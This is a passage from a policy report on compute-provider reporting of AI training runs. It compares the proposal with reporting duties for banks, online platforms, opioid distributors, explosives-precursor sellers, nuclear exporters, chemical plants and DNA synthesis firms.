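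The method depends on the developer's cooperation, so it is much better suited to a developer that wants to show it is keeping a commitment than to one with something to hide. A proof about one job also doesn't cover jobs on other chips. A government could use the provider's records to check whether the developer had left any chips out, but it would need legal access to those records.

The table applies these rules to suppliers in the United States in December 2026. "Yes" means the disclosure should not violate a statute or a typical negotiated contract.

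| Information | Recipient | Lawful now? | What would change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own chips and power capacity | Anyone | Yes, unless it reveals a customer | No change needed |
| Size and dates of a named customer's lawful run | US government | No, without consent or a legal demand | A statute requiring reports, or a consent clause in the contract |
| Same | European Commission | The 1986 act allows it; the contract normally forbids it | Consent, or a European reporting duty that binds the provider |
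| Same | Press or public | The 1986 act allows it; the contract normally forbids it | Consent |
| Same | Rival provider | The contract normally forbids it, and competition law may | Consent and a competition-law exemption |
| Customer's code, data or model weights | US government | No, except under a warrant, with consent or in some emergencies | Proofs that the customer makes through confidential computing |
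| Subjects and grading rules in a data order | US government | The 1986 act does not apply; the contract and trade-secret law normally forbid it | Consent, or a statute covering data vendors |
| Customer's suspected breach of export rules | US government | An individual may disclose trade secrets in confidence; the company's position is less clear | A safe harbour for companies |
| Total compute of many customers | Anyone | Usually, if nobody can pick out one customer and the contracts allow the statistics | Standard contract terms that permit aggregate figures |

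## Reporting by banks and online platforms

American banks are legally protected from being sued for reporting customers to the Treasury, a protection compute providers lack. Congress added it in 1992 to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to disclose information to the government. Online platforms have had to report child sexual abuse material on their services since the late 1990s. Banks and platforms each file millions of reports a year, and auditors, academics and critics have had decades to examine how useful those reports are.

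### What a bank must report

Banks file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The currency transaction report takes no judgement: a bank files one whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The suspicious activity report takes a good deal. Under the rules in eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks*, the government's online edition of its regulations, a bank must file one on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

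- the money comes from crime, or the customer is disguising where it came from
- the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for that customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The "reason to suspect" standard requires a bank to monitor accounts, and the bank cannot defend itself by saying that nobody was watching. Banks therefore run monitoring software, and staff review what it flags. The bank then has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect, and must telephone the police at once if the crime is still going on.

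A test of what is normal for the customer would also suit compute, and the cash rules already combine such a test with a fixed threshold. A bank may stop filing cash reports on government departments, most companies listed on the main stock exchanges, and businesses it knows handle a lot of cash, as long as it reviews the companies every year. But if an exempt customer's yearly cash total rises sharply, the bank can still be obliged to file a suspicious activity report. A similar compute rule would require reports on known frontier developers only when their use jumped. However, a bank's suspicion always concerns a possible breach of law, and a jump in compute use is legal.

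### Protection and silence

The safe harbour shields the bank and its staff from liability to anyone for making a report or for not telling the customer about it. It also covers voluntary reports of possible violations of law. Nobody at the bank may reveal that a suspicious activity report exists. If a court subpoenas one, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. Officials are under a similar ban.

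The ban covers the report, but the bank may still discuss the underlying facts, though banks seem to have been more cautious than the law requires. In September 2026 five regulators reminded them of this distinction, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank may tell a customer that it has restricted an account because of possible fraud, and may ask where the money came from.

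Compute providers would need to keep reports secret from their customers only in some cases. A money launderer who learns of a report moves the money, and a shell company renting chips for a banned developer would presumably move its work elsewhere. But if a law required providers to report every run above a set size, secrecy would achieve little, because developers would know the rule, just as bank customers know about cash reports.

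The safe harbour protects only reports of possible violations, however, so Congress could not simply copy it. A new law would have to name the lawful activity that providers must or may report, and protect reports of it.

### When splitting a payment is the crime

A fixed threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it, so Congress made it an offence to split up cash transactions to avoid a report. The offence is called structuring and is set out in section 5324 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code. Suppose someone sells a boat for $27,000 in cash and deposits $9,000 on each of three days. The money was earned legally, and each deposit is legal on its own. The seller has committed a crime if they divided the money to avoid the cash report, but not if the buyer paid in three instalments, so the prosecutor has to prove the purpose. The deposits can still be reported, because $9,000 is above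 the $5,000 floor for suspicious activity reports and a bank that notices the pattern has to file one.

For years the tax authorities used the structuring offence to seize the accounts of small shops and restaurants that earned their money legally but kept their deposits under $10,000, until Congress restricted the practice in 2019. A law against structuring compute would risk catching innocent people more often, because developers have several good reasons to divide their work among clouds, while few people have a good reason to make repeated deposits of $9,900.

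The Patriot Act of 2001 lets banks and other financial institutions that register with FinCEN share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorism. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), more than 7,200 institutions had registered, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such an exchange. Compute providers have no such permission, and if banks are a guide, they might not use one much.

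### Millions of reports and few leads

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million cash reports. Officials at 464 agencies ran 2.5 million searches of the database through FinCEN's own tool, and agencies with a direct connection ran another 61 million.

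Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) mostly find the reports after they have identified a suspect. In 88.6% of the cases they opened that year, the main subject already appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report.

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Nicholas Anthony (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against the whole reporting system. If reports mainly help once the police have a suspect, Anthony argues, the police can get a warrant for the suspect's bank records instead. Anthony also recounts a former FinCEN director's story of asking the FBI what it did with the reports and being told that they were a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

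The 275 in Anthony's title is only an estimate for a single agency, based on the number of cases it opened in earlier years. It leaves out the FBI, which made 5,957 arrests connected to reports in 2025, and it includes only cases that began with suspicious activity reports. Including cases that began in other ways raises the estimate to about 308.

The same figures imply that about 28 IRS investigations began with one of the 21.5 million cash reports, or one for every 760,000. For suspicious activity reports, the rate was about one in 17,500. A report filed because someone judged a transaction suspicious was thus some 40 times as likely to start an IRS investigation as one triggered by a threshold. If compute reporting worked the same way, automatic reports of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would be useful records to consult later but a poor source of leads.

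Few banks learn whether their reports helped. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law-enforcement agencies usually keep no data on which reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell the banks. Banks later told GAO (2024) that they wanted advice on writing better reports and more information about the main threats. The U.S. Code now requires statistics on how often reports lead to a subpoena or warrant and how long that takes, but Anthony complains that the full figures are five years overdue.

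Some police forces also lack direct access to the database, and GAO warned in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) that they might be making too little use of it. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), GAO counted roughly 167 million cash reports over ten years and concluded that the government could reduce the burden on banks and still give investigators useful information.

FinCEN also runs a system in which the government asks institutions about specific people, which requires far fewer reports. An agency that suspects somebody of money laundering or terrorism sends the name to FinCEN, which asks nearly 14,000 institutions to check their records. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 matches. An authority worried about one little-known AI company could ask the large compute providers to check their records in an afternoon, if the law let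 them answer.

### Why banks report too much

A bank that misses a money launderer may face a very large fine, but the safe harbour protects it if it files a pointless report, which takes only an hour of somebody's time. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, most of it on TD Bank, and in August 2026 it fined the American brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS $125 million. A sensible compliance officer therefore files when in doubt, which critics call defensive reporting.

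Defensive reporting is hard to measure, since nobody records which reports were worthless. The best figures on waste concern reports that the rules require. Many states allow the sale of cannabis but federal law does not, so banks have to file on cannabis businesses even when nothing else is wrong. About 80% of these filings only record that the customer is in that trade, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). This shows that the system collects many reports containing no suspicion, but not that compliance officers filed them out of fear.

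Regulators are trying to change the incentives. Proposals from FinCEN and three other agencies in April 2026, and from the Federal Reserve in July, would have banks concentrate on riskier customers. The Federal Reserve would pursue "significant or systemic" failures and overlook isolated ones. In August the Treasury made permanent the 2025 exemption of American companies from reporting their beneficial owners, as Morrison Foerster notes. This makes banks' work harder. On 3 December Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported that the Financial Action Task Force, the international standard-setter on money laundering, and two other bodies had found American controls inadequate, despite 26 million reports a year.

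Compute providers would respond to fines as banks do, by reporting every large job. This would be tolerable because few of their customers could pay for a frontier run. Suppose there are 40 such customers, each renting from three providers, with all three reporting on the customer every quarter. The government would receive 480 reports a year, fewer than the number of suspicious activity reports FinCEN receives in an hour. One official could read them all, telephone the provider about the odd ones, and tell it afterwards whether the report had been worth sending. But the number of reports would stay small only if the reporting threshold were high. A duty to report anything that a workload classifier flags would also cover the many innocent customers whose jobs resemble training.

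### Platforms must tell but need not look

The law requires less of online platforms. A platform that gains "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline, a clearinghouse run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. It also raised the maximum fine for a knowing failure to report, which for the largest platforms is now $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that, according to the text of the statute in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. Platforms decide what to include in a report and have no obligation to monitor their users or search for violations.

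The Stored Communications Act would normally stop a platform from handing over a user's files, so Congress added an exception for reports to NCMEC. Compute providers have no similar exception for usage records. The reporting statute restricts what NCMEC and the police may reveal about a report, but it contains no general ban on telling the user. Platforms often suspend the user's account, which is a strong hint that a report was made.

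Platforms don't have to look for child sexual abuse material, so the number of reports depends on how hard each one chooses to look. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook sent 17.8 million reports in 2023 and Apple sent 267, although Apple also stores a great many people's pictures. In December 2020, a change in EU privacy rules stopped platforms from scanning voluntarily. Reports about EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, though abuse itself presumably did not fall that much. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026.

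A compute provider required only to report what it knows would be in Apple's position. If it never estimated the size of its customers' training runs, it would never learn anything it had to report, and some providers might prefer that.

### The Fourth Amendment

Congress has a constitutional reason for not ordering platforms to search. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not bind private companies. Courts usually treat a search without a warrant as unreasonable. If the government makes a company search, the company becomes the government's agent, and a judge may throw out whatever it found, which could let offenders go free. Defendants have often argued that the existing duty to report turns platforms into government agents. Courts have rejected this argument, partly because the statute states that platforms need not search.

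In 2016 a federal appeals court held, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, that NCMEC was a government body or agent and had carried out a warrantless search by opening a user's email and four attached images. NCMEC has since been wary of telling platforms what to look for. In 2021 another appeals court ruled that police need a warrant to open a reported file if nobody at the platform had opened it first. Two other appeals courts have ruled the opposite. Platforms often find illegal images by automatic matching and report them unopened, so the 2021 ruling delays many investigations.

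Banks have to monitor their customers' accounts. Courts allow this because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over a bank's own records. A cloud provider's invoices and chip-hour records are much like bank records. A duty to inspect a customer's code, training data or model weights would be much more like a duty to read email. Detailed telemetry is somewhere in between. It reveals more than an invoice, and in 2018 the Supreme Court gave some protection to the location records that phone companies keep. A sensible law would limit any monitoring duty to records similar to invoices.

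The risk of losing evidence also matters less for early warning. Judges exclude evidence from criminal trials, and a health agency that learned of a powerful new model would be preparing for it, not prosecuting anyone. A customer could still ask a court to stop the searches, and prosecutors in any export-control case that grew out of them would risk losing their evidence.

### Reports that look alike

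The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of them, and NCMEC marked about 53,000 as urgent. These totals are a poor measure of abuse, because one offender can generate hundreds of reports and one outrageous picture can circulate for years. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an audit of platforms' published figures, found that the long rise in reports mostly followed growth in users. It also found that about half the firms published no data or severely flawed data.

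Grossman and colleagues, at the Stanford Internet Observatory, interviewed 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and elsewhere to find out why officers could not keep up with the reports. Officers received too many, and they could not tell beforehand which were most serious. Two reports may each show that a person uploaded one illegal image, but an investigation may find a child being abused in one person's home and nothing more in the other's. Platforms made this worse by leaving important fields blank or failing to mark an image as a widely shared meme. Some would not assign engineers to make the form fill in automatically, and staff who knew how to write a good report kept leaving. Estimates of the share of reports sent to specialist American police units that led to an arrest ranged from 5% to 7.6%.

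Those rates are much better than any the bank figures suggest, although the two aren't strictly comparable. NCMEC had already sorted the reports, and the police units received only about 900,000 of the 36 million made in 2023, because more than nine in ten concerned other countries.

Several things have improved since. The REPORT Act makes platforms keep reported material for a year, up from 90 days, which was often too little time for the police to request it. The Act also allowed NCMEC to publish guidelines on recognising trafficking and enticement, which NCMEC has done. Pfefferkorn (2024) notes in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that an industry group, the Tech Coalition, published a free guide to writing reports. In *Briefly*, NCMEC says it classed about 50% of reports in 2023 and 22% in 2024 as "informational" because they lacked detail or repeated a familiar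 image, though it cautions that better reports were only part of the reason for the drop.

Some reports are still nearly useless. In 2025 the AI division of Amazon, which is also a large compute provider, sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. The reports contained no information that could help anyone find an offender or a victim, and NCMEC listed the division among twelve companies whose reports mostly lacked enough detail to show where the offence took place. NCMEC noted a significant improvement in early 2026.

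### What counts as knowing

Platforms can at least agree on what they are reporting. Analysts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) check a child sexual abuse image at least three times before adding its digital fingerprint to a list of more than 12 million. The 78 companies that use the list can report a match without predicting anything, because possessing the image is already a crime.

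A compute provider has no list to match training runs against. No run is illegal because of what the model will be able to do, and nobody can predict the model's capabilities from the chips. If a law required providers to report "dangerous capabilities" once they had actual knowledge of them, most would truthfully answer that they had none. If it required them to report suspicions, they would have to guess, as banks do, but without the decades of convictions from which banks have learned what money laundering looks like. Like $10,000 in cash, a FLOP count works as a reporting trigger because anyone can check it. A provider can use it to report a large run without claiming to know what the model will do, just as a bank reports a $10,000 deposit without claiming to know what the customer will buy.

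## Reporting by sellers of drugs, chemicals, nuclear goods and DNA

Governments have asked sellers of several kinds of dangerous goods to report suspicious orders. A drug wholesaler that reports a pharmacy may lose one of its best accounts, whereas a bank rarely loses much money by reporting a customer. A compute provider that reported a frontier developer would be in the wholesaler's position. The American opioid trade provides the most complete evidence of how sellers behave when a suspicious customer is also profitable.

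### Opioids

American drug wholesalers, known as distributors, buy medicines from manufacturers and ship them to pharmacies. Since the 1970s the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has required each distributor to run a system that detects suspicious orders for controlled drugs, and to report those orders. Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large, unusually frequent or outside a normal pattern. The rule gives no number of pills, so each distributor has to decide what is unusual.

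The drug distributor Masters Pharmaceutical paid the DEA $500,000 in 2009 to settle charges that it had not reported orders from rogue internet pharmacies, and it promised to build a better detection system. The federal appeals court ruling *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (D.C. Cir. 2017) describes how that system worked. For each drug, a computer program set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total over the previous six months. If that total was 10,000 tablets, the program would stop an order that took the 30-day total to 10,500. It also stopped orders that came too often or at odd times. Staff then had to telephone the pharmacy for an explanation, verify it independently, and obtain a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the last month. They could ship the order if the explanation held up, but otherwise had to report and refuse it.

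Whenever staff released a held order, the new total became the customer's next limit, so a pharmacy that grew by 10% a month could triple its purchases in a year. The same test would flag frontier developers too often to be useful. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, so it would have exceeded its own six-month record almost continuously.

The program worked, but on hundreds of occasions the staff neither reported a held order nor investigated it properly. They deleted some orders and cut others down to a size that looked normal, then shipped them. They filled others after noting that they were doing so "with reservation", without telling the DEA. One pharmacy explained its large oxycodone orders by saying that it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters asked for the names of the homes. Another told Masters that controlled drugs made up 30% of its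 prescriptions when its own records showed nearly 70%. Masters charged a third pharmacy $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32, which should have led staff to ask who was paying the difference.

Masters argued that a held order was not yet a suspicious one. The DEA's administrative judge had largely agreed, reasoning that a distributor had to report an order only when it thought the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs to the black market, and found only one failure to report. The head of the DEA rejected that reading because suspicion requires much less evidence than likelihood, and revoked the company's licence to sell controlled drugs. The appeals court upheld the revocation in June 2017. It ruled that an order the system flagged counted as suspicious until somebody dispelled the suspicion, and that a distributor that did not want to investigate could report the order and decline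 to ship it.

Under the same standard, a compute provider would have to report every flag from its workload classifier that it had not cleared, including false flags, which were three in four of the flags in the earlier example of 1,000 jobs. The provider could avoid the work of clearing flags only by giving up the sales.

Masters was a small company, but large ones also failed to report. McKesson, one of the biggest distributors, had paid $13.25 million in 2008 over similar failures, and in January 2017 it agreed to pay a record $150 million over new allegations, according to the DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement For Failure To Report* (2017). In Colorado, McKesson had handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in five years and reported 16 of them. All 16 involved a customer it had recently dropped, so it lost no sales by reporting them. The 2017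 penalty was less than 0.1% of McKesson's yearly revenue, which was then almost $200 billion.

The best evidence of motive comes from Rochester Drug Cooperative, a distributor in New York State. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, between 2012 and 2017 the company opened accounts for pharmacies without checking them, raised customers' order limits, and shipped orders that its own compliance program had marked as suspicious. It knowingly failed to report those orders while assuring the DEA that it had procedures to report them. Prosecutors counted at least 2,000 suspicious orders among some 1.5 million, and the company had reported four. Its sales of oxycodone tablets rose from 4.7 million in 2012 to 42.2 million in 2016, and the pay of its chief executive, whom a jury convicted in 2022, more than doubled.

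If McKesson's Colorado orders had been suspicious at the rate prosecutors found among Rochester's, about one in 750, the company should have filed about 2,100 reports instead of 16. Rochester's customers were probably worse than average, but hardly enough to explain the whole difference.

McKesson and Cardinal Health shipped 12.3 million opioid doses between 2006 and 2014 to one pharmacy in Mount Gay-Shamrock, a West Virginia town of fewer than 2,000 people, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Issues Second Probe for Nation’s Largest Distributors on Pill Dumping Allegations*. That volume was obviously odd, even without a statistical model. Eric Eyre reported in the Charleston Gazette-Mail that a top executive at Miami-Luken, an Ohio distributor, had lost responsibility for flagging suspect orders, and that congressional investigators had asked for the personnel records.

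Distributors argued that they did not create demand and only filled orders from licensed pharmacies for prescriptions written by licensed doctors, according to a statement by a subcommittee chairman of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018). The chairman replied that the law also required them to know their customers. But the defence had some merit. The DEA sets a yearly ceiling on oxycodone production, and it raised that ceiling about fourfold between 2002 and 2013. In 2022, after a long trial, a federal judge in West Virginia ruled for the three largest distributors, attributing the volume of pills mainly to doctors' prescribing, though an appeals court revived the case in October 2025. A compute provider could similarly argue that it does not decide what its customers train.

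The government also failed to use the reports it received. Besides suspicious orders, distributors had to report every sale of the strongest opioids, so the shipments to Mount Gay-Shamrock were in a DEA database all along. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the headquarters database of suspicious orders contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 companies, because the others sent theirs to local offices. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) criticised both the DEA and the distributors. The committee's staff wanted Congress to specify what distributors must do, according to Ripon Advance's *Failures by DEA, drug distributors contributed to West Virginia’s opioid crisis*. It's impossible to say how many deaths honest reporting would have prevented, since the DEA might not have read the reports.

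A national opioid settlement worth up to $21 billion took effect in 2022. To address the conflict of interest, it requires the three largest distributors to keep sales staff out of decisions about suspicious orders. They must also fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their shipment data. Previously, when a pharmacy bought from several distributors, each saw only its own sales. Compute buyers could exploit the same gap by splitting their purchases among cloud providers.

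Distributors have since become much stricter. Pharmacists complain that distributors cut off orders at secret limits, and that patients with genuine prescriptions go without. Large penalties thus pushed distributors from under-reporting to something like the defensive reporting of banks, with the added harm that refused orders can leave patients in pain.

### Explosives ingredients

Terrorists have made bombs from chemicals that are also used in fertiliser, hair dye and nail-polish remover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars the public from buying the stronger versions, except where a country issues licences, and requires sellers of a longer list of chemicals to report suspicious transactions. Sellers judge what is suspicious, and no set quantity triggers a report. Signs include a customer who can't explain what the product is for, refuses to show identification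 or wants an unusual amount. Guidance by the Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator, NCTV (2021), also tells sellers to check again if a regular customer changes its contact person or orders much more than before.

According to a European Parliament summary, sellers have 24 hours to report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point, which must answer day and night. Online marketplaces have the same duty. Sellers can choose whether to refuse the sale, but they must report attempted purchases as well as completed ones. The 24 hours begin when the seller considers the transaction suspicious, so there is no deadline if the seller never does.

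The rule has had at least one clear success. In 2015 a shop in Germany reported a suspicious purchase of chemicals, which helped police stop a planned attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018). The buyer had given a false identity, so a KYC check that only recorded the name would have missed what the shop assistant noticed. The Commission mentions several other plots that sellers' reports helped to stop, but gives no details. These cases fell under an earlier version of the regulation.

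The same assessment found that reporting varied greatly between countries and that figures were rarely available. One country of five million people had recorded roughly 150 reports in about three and a half years, mostly from public authorities and the police, so shops must have contributed few of them. Other attackers had bought restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to need them for work.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Evaluatie van de Wet precursoren voor explosieven* (Kruize and Gruter, 2021) traced 413 reports that reached the police's explosives specialists between 2017 and 2020, about 100 a year in a country of 17 million. Online platforms sent 42% of them and shops 39%. The specialists thought that most of the buyers were innocent, such as cleaners living in Germany who crossed the border to buy cheaper bleach in bulk. They passed 90 reports, or 22%, to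 regional police for investigation. The outcomes are unknown because the regional units did not report back, although the police and the counter-terrorism coordinator had agreed in 2015 that they should.

Several sellers told Kruize and Gruter that hearing nothing back made them less willing to report. Inspectors who visited about 200 shops a year found that only 31% knew the law in 2018 and 34% in 2019. Staff could recognise and handle a suspicious purchase in fewer than one shop in four. The inspectors may have chosen shops they already doubted, so the figures for all shops could be better. But undercover purchases by the police also led to hardly any reports.

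A few shop assistants who did notice stopped an attack. That may justify the whole system, but the Dutch authorities could not have shown that it worked. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists another evaluation, whose public consultation ran until June 2025. The chemicals rule depends on every cashier in a hardware shop, but a compute rule would need far fewer people to understand it because a dozen large providers can each train a compliance team.

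### Nuclear and dual-use goods

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a contractor to a uranium-enrichment company in the Netherlands in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. He built Pakistan's enrichment programme by ordering parts from European companies, and later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

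Many of those parts were dual-use goods, with ordinary industrial uses too. Manufacturers could see that the orders were strange but had little reason to object. In the late 1970s, officials asked a Dutch company not to deliver thousands of special steel tubes to Pakistan. The company delivered them anyway, because the tubes were not on the list of goods that needed a licence. In Britain, a member of parliament asked ministers in 1978 about a sale of inverters, which control the speed of motors, to the same programme. The tip reportedly came from a supplier that had lost the contract to a rival. Ministers then restricted inverter exports, but a first batch had already been shipped.

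Suppliers also did little to expose the network in October 2003. American and British intelligence agencies had informants inside it, and their work led to the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Managers of the Malaysian factory that made the parts told police they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Khan's associates had divided the work so that each manufacturer saw a few components that could plausibly have had an innocent use. An American compute provider hosting one part of a divided training run could also say it did not know what its part was for, and that might well be true.

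Leybold, a German maker of vacuum equipment, sold to several countries' secret nuclear programmes in the 1980s. It adopted a policy of putting non-proliferation ahead of sales only after the scandal, in the early 1990s, and began to pass suspicious enquiries to the German authorities. An enquiry can be more useful than an order because it shows what a programme lacks before anyone has supplied it. A data vendor learns something similar from a request like Tencent's. But one of Leybold's former managers went on to work for Khan's network, and a German court convicted him in 2008.

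Governments responded to Khan mostly by making exporters responsible for goods that are not on any control list. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to adopt and enforce export controls. Under European rules that began in the 1990s, an exporter that knows an unlisted item is intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon must notify its government, which then decides whether to require a licence. The governments that supply most nuclear equipment also tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that the buyer can't simply go to another supplier country. Nobody outside those governments knows how many reports companies make or how many they should have made. Exporters can also avoid the duty to report by asking no questions, unless the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as American export law does.

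### Chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, companies report chemicals based on quantity rather than suspicion. The treaty sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, and sets a yearly threshold for each list. For example, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on the least restricted list has to declare it. The national government sends the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects a selection of the plants. It carried out about 240 industry inspections a year before the pandemic.

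Governments must also declare planned production of the listed chemicals before the year begins, and report any later change at least five days before it happens. These declarations give early warning of a lawful activity. Compute laws require no reporting this regular, although the EU's required notification of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations comes close. Companies don't lose customers by declaring, because their competitors must declare too and the treaty's confidentiality rules limit who can read the figures.

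Trade declarations provide a second check. The exporting and importing countries both declare shipments of many listed chemicals, so a false figure from one should differ from the other's. In practice a large share of the figures do not match, mostly because countries count and round differently. If a developer and its compute provider both reported the same training run, they would first need to agree on a number format and on what counts as part of the run.

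Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have turned up mistakes in declarations, but no hidden weapons programme. Syria stayed outside the treaty until 2013, after it had used sarin, and inspectors later found that its declaration was incomplete. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a site in another country, but none ever has. The system therefore gives good evidence about companies with nothing to hide, but its effect on the others is harder to measure, since it may have deterred some of them.

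### DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply parts of a dangerous virus. Several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and to check the customer. In 2010, US government guidance asked companies to contact the FBI if they could not resolve a concern. The agreement and the guidance were both voluntary. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less.

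The check compares the product itself with a list, an advantage no compute provider has. A match still proves little, because vaccine researchers order such genes legitimately. The company then has to judge the customer, much as Masters was supposed to judge a pharmacy, but it has less temptation to overlook a suspicious customer because one order is a tiny part of its sales.

Nobody publishes how many orders companies have refused or reported. In an authorised test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The companies' existing screening software could have caught many of the orders. The result was much worse than in the power-meter tests on disguised training runs.

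The Biden administration announced in 2024 that federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA from companies that screened orders. The policy rested on Biden's executive order on AI, as did the duty to report training runs, and its future became uncertain soon after that order was revoked. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. A Senate bill from early 2026 would have the Commerce Department require screening, but it does not appear to have become law. In 2026 an American company could still sell DNA without screening the order.

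### The five regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Threshold | Who receives the report | What it caught | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids (US) | Order unusual for the customer | None in the rule; each distributor sets its own | DEA | Some rogue pharmacies, often years late | Distributors kept profitable customers; the DEA made little use of its data |
| Explosives ingredients (EU) | Seller's suspicion | None for reports | National contact point, within 24 hours | A 2015 plot in Frankfurt, and reportedly others | Many shops did not know the rule; Dutch sellers got no feedback |
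| Nuclear and dual-use goods | Exporter's knowledge of a weapons use | None for unlisted goods | National export authority | Some enquiries after the 1990s; little of Khan's network | Each supplier saw only a few parts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making or using a listed chemical | Fixed quantity for each list | National government, then the inspectors in The Hague | Errors in declarations | Countries outside the treaty, or willing to lie |
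| DNA synthesis (US) | Match with a dangerous gene, or a doubtful customer | Length of DNA, in government guidance | FBI, by request | No published record | Voluntary; most companies missed a disguised test |

The reports that worked best came from sellers that risked little revenue by reporting. The German shop gave up a small sale, and chemical companies lose little to their rivals, which declare the same things. The worst reporting came from opioid distributors, whose suspicious customers were their fastest-growing ones. How well a supplier reports depends on how much of its revenue it would risk, and some compute providers would risk a larger share than McKesson, which supplied thousands of pharmacies. CoreWeave gets most of its revenue from a single customer, and several cloud companies also own shares in the developers they serve.

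Reporting was more complete where rules set fixed quantities than where sellers had to judge what was suspicious, because an inspector can check a quantity afterwards. However, fixed quantities did not expose concealed activity, and the Frankfurt plot would not have met any sensible threshold. A second record of the same transaction helped only when somebody compared the two, which the DEA failed to do for years. Five regimes are too few to separate these causes. Chemical companies, for example, may declare honestly mainly because hardly any of them want to make nerve gas. The effect of money is better documented than the other effects, because prosecutors could compare Rochester's flagged orders with its reports and sales.

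## Deciding whether and what suppliers should report

Heim and colleagues want to give compute providers more duties than any opioid distributor had.

### Four roles for compute providers

Their proposal gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect a developer's code, data and model weights from theft. As record keepers, they store basic information about who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check who the customer is and whether its activity matches what it has told regulators. As enforcers, they restrict compute for customers who break the rules, such as a developer without a legally required licence. Airlines are one precedent, since they keep records on passengers, check their identity and refuse to let some board.

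Of the four roles proposed for cloud providers, record keeping and verification matter most for early warning. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a related but separate task that a law would have to require, so a provider could fill all four roles without telling anyone about a model before its release. They also want providers to keep records on domestic as well as foreign customers who use compute at frontier scale. No federal rule has ever required records on the domestic ones.

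A provider's roles can also conflict. The better it protects a customer's secrets, for instance with confidential computing, the less it can see of what that customer is doing. Enforcement would also let a provider cut off a company it may be competing with.

### What Microsoft is asking for

Microsoft has supported customer checks since May 2023, when it called for checks like those banks carry out, and for licences for the most capable models and the data centres that train and run them (Fortune, 2023). In July it included support for expanded know-your-customer rules in its voluntary commitments on AI (Microsoft, 2023).

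Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, renewed the call on 8 December 2026 for the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reported that he also asked Congress to give a federal agency the power to impose safety standards, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

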